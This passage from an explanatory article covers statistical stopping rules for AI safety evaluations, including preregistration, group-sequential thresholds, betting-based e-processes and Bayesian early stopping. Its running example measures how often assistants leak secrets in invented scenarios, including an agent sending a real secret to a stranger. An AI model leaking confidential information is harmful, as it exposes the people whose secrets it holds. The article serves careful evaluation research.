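A clinical trial may recruit patients for years and can seldom be repeated, but an experiment with 4,000 answers may finish in an afternoon and cost little, so researchers can rerun it without asking permission. They can also see the results as they arrive. Khosravi and Huo describe people cutting evaluations short when the ranking seems clear and extending them when two models seem close. They point out that stopping when the intervals look decisive tends to mean stopping exactly when one of the intervals is wrong.

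Parts of the experiment can also change halfway through. A researcher who reads six leaks from the first 50 answers may decide that two are borderline and tighten the labelling rule. A provider may replace the model without changing its name. If all the answers without the warning were collected before the replacement and all those with it afterwards, any effect of the new model would look like an effect of the warning. Requesting answers from both conditions in one random order spreads such a change evenly across them.

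### A rule that works in practice

For the invented experiment, the plan could give these instructions:

1. Collect all 4,000 answers and then stop, whatever they show.
2. Record the exact version of every model and of the judge, along with the temperature, the system prompts and the labelling rule. If a provider withdraws a version during the run, discard that model's answers under both conditions and start that model again.
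3. Put the scenarios, models and conditions in a random order generated from a recorded seed.
4. Deposit the plan in a dated public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, before the first answer.
5. Fix prompts and labelling problems on a separate set of pilot scenarios, and keep those scenarios out of the results.
6. During the run, monitor only technical failures, totalled over both conditions. Start the judge after the last answer has arrived.
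7. Repeat a failed call up to three times, but never repeat an answer because of its content.
8. Stop early only for harm or when the run reaches its spending limit, and report the stop, the reason and all the answers collected.
9. List every departure from the plan next to the results.

Running the judge only after all the answers have been collected is probably the easiest safeguard, because researchers can't decide when to stop based on a leak rate they haven't seen. They lose nothing by waiting if they have already checked the judge on pilot answers.

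Stopping early because of a spending limit usually has nothing to do with the number of leaks, so the ordinary intervals remain valid for the smaller sample, provided the order was random. Stopping because of harm does depend on the outcomes. If an agent connected to a real e-mail account sends a real secret to a stranger, the researcher should stop at once, but the observed leak rate will then be too high, for the same reason as in the one-in-$N$ example. The report should give the counts and the reason for stopping, and should not present the usual interval as if the sample size had been fixed.

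Publishing a plan does not prevent deviations. It lets readers see them, and this is most useful when the planned analysis fails.

### Planned and simpler models side by side

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies of how well people can check an AI system's answers. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with the help of a language model that was right 75% of the time. The researchers set the sample size with a power analysis and replaced participants who were excluded under the criteria in the preregistered plan. After a 20-person pilot showed that too few eligible people were taking part, they widened recruitment, as the plan allowed. Nobody from the pilot joined the main study.

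The plan called for mixed models with random effects for participants and questions and several extra fixed effects, such as a numeracy score. Across the seven hypotheses tested by regression, the planned model failed to converge twice and gave a singular fit twice. Recchia and colleagues describe these models as overspecified and report their results alongside those of simpler ones. Wherever both versions produced a result, they led to the same conclusion. They also correct a logical error in the plan, which nested participants within the experimental groups even though most of the models already included group as a fixed effect.

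Reporting both versions lets readers see that the switch did not create the findings. One weakness of the simpler models is that they drop the random effects along with the extra fixed effects, and so treat one person's answers as independent. Removing the extra fixed effects first would have stayed closer to the plan. Where the planned model failed to converge, readers have only the simpler model's results.

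The second study shows what an early stop could have done. It tested whether research guidelines written by a language model help people check that model's answers. The plan was for 106 participants in two waves, and 67 completed the first. All three main outcomes were then worse with the guidelines, and all three differences would have been significant:

| Outcome | p-value, wave 1 (67 people) | p-value, both waves (106 people) |
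|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 0.027 | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds given to the correct answer | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| Rise in those log-odds | 0.018 | 0.09 |

If the researchers had stopped after the first wave, they could have reported that the guidelines do harm, but none of the main tests was significant in the full sample.

Noise may not be the whole explanation. Between the waves, Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer, so the guidelines may have been harmful only under the original conditions. They disclose that they had not planned these changes, report each wave separately and label those analyses exploratory.

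A planned secondary analysis of the full sample, using a mixed model, did find a significant disadvantage (p = 0.010). It estimated almost the same difference in the rise as the main test, 0.16 compared with 0.17, but with a standard error of 0.060 instead of about 0.094. The mixed model has an intercept for each participant but no random slope for how much each participant's answers improved, so its standard error is probably too small. Because the plan had named the simple comparison of participants as the primary analysis, the researchers could not make the more striking result the primary one afterwards.

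### Planned looks with stricter limits

Some researchers have good reasons to look early, and they can do so without extra false alarms if they make each look stricter. Group-sequential designs, which clinical trials have used for decades, fix the number of looks in advance and choose thresholds that keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. Pocock's method from 1977 uses the same threshold every time. O'Brien and Fleming's method from 1979 demands overwhelming evidence at first and relaxes towards the end. For five equally spaced looks, the thresholds are:

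| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits make stopping early more likely, but keeping 80% power with them raises the maximum sample size by about 23%, compared with about 3% for O'Brien and Fleming's. An experiment that needs 145 scenarios to detect a fall from 12% to 4% would need up to about 178 with Pocock's limits, or 149 with O'Brien and Fleming's. If Model A's p-value of 0.039 came at the fifth look, it would be narrowly significant under O'Brien and Fleming's limits but not significant under Pocock's, so the researcher has to choose the method before the first look.

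The standard thresholds assume independent observations. When each scenario is repeated, researchers should look at the results only after completing all the repeats of every scenario started so far. *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) calculates both kinds of limit for clustered data from the estimated variances and correlations of the results at successive looks. Researchers can also set the limits by simulation. *Let Them Peek* (2026) studies online experiments that compare two versions of a product. It calibrates its stopping rules on about 100,000 simulated experiments whose correlations match real data, then applies the rules without further adjustment.

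In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's method to evaluate 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when the 95% interval narrowed to 2.5 points either side of the score reduced computation by 80%. Stopping when further data barely narrowed the interval reduced computation by 44%, and the final interval was only 0.132 points wider on each side than with the full benchmark.

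These savings are relative to running the entire benchmark. Much of the 80% saving probably comes from accepting a wider interval, so a fixed sample chosen for that width would also achieve much of it. For a single yes-or-no rate with independent answers, about 1,540 answers are enough for an interval of 2.5 percentage points either side, whatever the true rate. Checking the results during the run mainly saves the extra answers that a cautious researcher adds because the rate is unknown. Arviv and colleagues assume independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a number of looks set in advance, and they do not correct for comparing many pairs of models.

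### Bets that stay valid at every look

Another family of methods lets the researcher look after every item and stop at any time. Its main tool is the e-process, which one can picture as a gambler's money. Suppose a developer wants to show that an assistant leaks in fewer than 10% of conversations. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that leaks are rarer than that. After each new scenario, the money is multiplied by

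$$1+\tfrac23\,(0.10-x)$$

where $x$ is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. A clean answer multiplies the money by 1.067 and a leak multiplies it by 0.4.

If the true leak rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.067 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality (1939). The developer can therefore check after every answer, stop at 20 units and claim a leak rate below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim.

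Being free to check the results at any point requires more data. With no leaks, the gambler needs 47 answers to reach 20 units, while an exact test with a fixed size needs only 29. Each leak adds about 14 to the number of clean answers needed. After the invented 4 leaks in 100, the gambler would hold only 12.6 units, so the developer could not yet make the claim unless the total had reached 20 during an earlier clean stretch. The exact one-sided bound of 8.9%, calculated once at a fixed size of 100, would support the claim.

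The bet also requires that, when the average leak rate is 10%, the outcomes so far do not lower the chance of the next leak below 10%. Five bets on one scenario would break this condition, because a scenario that has given four clean answers will probably give a fifth. Placing one bet per scenario, with $x$ as the share of that scenario's answers that leak, avoids the problem.

A confidence sequence extends the idea to estimation. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. To build one, they bet against every possible rate and keep the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. They also tried choosing the most informative question at each step, but on some of their synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better.

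Khosravi and Huo use bets to rank models, with a separate gambler for each ordered pair. Their method requires a fixed set of models and, for a fixed benchmark, a random order of items. It allows any correlation between models on the same item. When they looked only once, halfway through the benchmark, the method confirmed about as many differences between models as the strongest fixed-sample method.

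The researcher still has to choose the target in advance. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) compares one confidence sequence for an overall average with separate sequences for every group of items. In a simplified benchmark with $J$ equal groups, combining the separate sequences makes the interval for the average at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide. With four equally sized groups of leak scenarios, combining a separate sequence for each would make the interval for the overall rate at least twice as wide.

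Bets can also support audits in which a person picks each new test based on the result of the last one. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a system performs below a chosen standard on some sizeable group of inputs, and sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. They stress that tests picked this way cannot estimate an average rate, so a red-teaming session analysed with their method could show that a model has a weak spot but not how often it leaks.

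### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Suppose there were 4 leaks in 100 answers, and the last answer was a leak. One researcher had planned 100 answers, and another had planned to stop at the fourth leak. The probabilities of their results are

$$\binom{100}{4}p^4(1-p)^{96}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{99}{3}p^4(1-p)^{96}$$

The two researchers' probabilities for the observed data differ only by a constant factor. A Bayesian analysis multiplies each probability by the prior and rescales the result, which removes the constant, so both researchers get the same posterior. But their one-sided p-values against a leak rate of 10% differ: 0.024 for the researcher who fixed the number of answers and 0.008 for the one who fixed the number of leaks.

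Bayesians see this as a flaw in p-values, since the model gave the same answers in both experiments and only the researchers' intentions differed. Under the Stopping Rule Principle, those intentions should not affect the conclusions drawn from the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives this principle as a key reason for using Bayesian methods to decide when an evaluation can end.

Critics reply that readers also need to know how often a procedure leads to false conclusions. With a flat prior and normally distributed data, a 95% credible interval has the same limits as the ordinary confidence interval. When there is no true effect, a Bayesian who checks that interval up to five times and stops as soon as it excludes zero will therefore claim an effect in 14% of experiments.

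Both positions are correct, but they concern different averages. If true values are distributed as the prior assumes, 95% credible intervals contain them 95% of the time under any stopping rule that uses only the data in the analysis. This coverage is not guaranteed for each individual true value. With a uniform prior, a researcher who stops at the first leak, on trial $N$, gets a posterior mean leak rate of $2/(N+2)$. This estimate is usually too high for a model that leaks 1% of the time and always too low for one that leaks 80% of the time. The errors balance only if leak rates of 1% and 80% are equally common, which is implausible for assistants that companies have trained to keep secrets.

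For a public safety claim, the critics' objection seems stronger, because the developer chooses both the prior and when to stop, and readers may disagree with both choices. The Bayesian argument also does not justify selective restarts, because a posterior based on one clean run is wrong if the researcher left out the data from nine others.

Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, turned the Bayesian approach into a Python library called optstop. It stops testing an item, or a group of items, when the credible interval is narrow enough, which by default means a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. He ran nine evaluations in full, each with about 200 items and ten repeats, and recorded where the library would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials, and 59% to 84% for yes-or-no scores. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.6 points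 on average and by 2.2 at most.

Agreement with the full run does not show that the intervals have the right coverage. In a separate simulation of yes-or-no scores, intervals labelled 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and notes that the library guarantees the width of its intervals but not their coverage. Another possible cause is that the interval describes the average over the tested items, so it may leave out uncertainty from the choice of items. The principle also applies strictly only to fixed priors. For single items, the library uses a prior that depends on the data, although the prior's influence fades as answers accumulate.

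The method assumes that the model does not change during the run and that outcomes within a group are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Items should come in random order, but Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, does not shuffle them by default.

Rare events need extra care because a short run of clean answers gives a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before applying its stopping rule. None of the nine evaluations had a rate low enough to trigger this adjustment, though Pilditch tested it separately. The adjustment applies only at the low end of the scale, so a researcher who coded safe answers as 1 and leaks as 0 would have a score near 100% and would lose the adjustment without any warning.

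### When to keep the size fixed

A fixed size is the better choice when answers are cheap and the scenarios already exist. At 2 cents each, the 4,000 invented answers would cost $80. Collecting 60% fewer would save $48, which might not pay for writing one more scenario. The savings matter more when people must label every answer, or when a single agent task uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing, as Pilditch notes some do.

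A sequential method controls error rates only for the quantities the researcher monitors. The invented experiment is meant to produce eight leak rates, four planned comparisons (which already need a correction for multiple testing) and a mixed-effects regression with its own fallback rules. With a fixed size, all of these can use the same 4,000 answers and ordinary methods. A sequential version would need simulations to calibrate the regression's limits, and stopping because one comparison was clear would leave the others short of data. Stopping early for a large effect also exaggerates that effect on average, even with corrected thresholds.

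Sequential methods suit a single decision based on expensive or risky trials, such as whether to keep testing an agent that can send real e-mails. A researcher who is unsure can plan one look at the data halfway through. With O'Brien and Fleming's limits, the significance threshold is about 0.005 at that look and 0.048 at the end, and the largest possible sample is less than 1% larger than in a fixed-size design.
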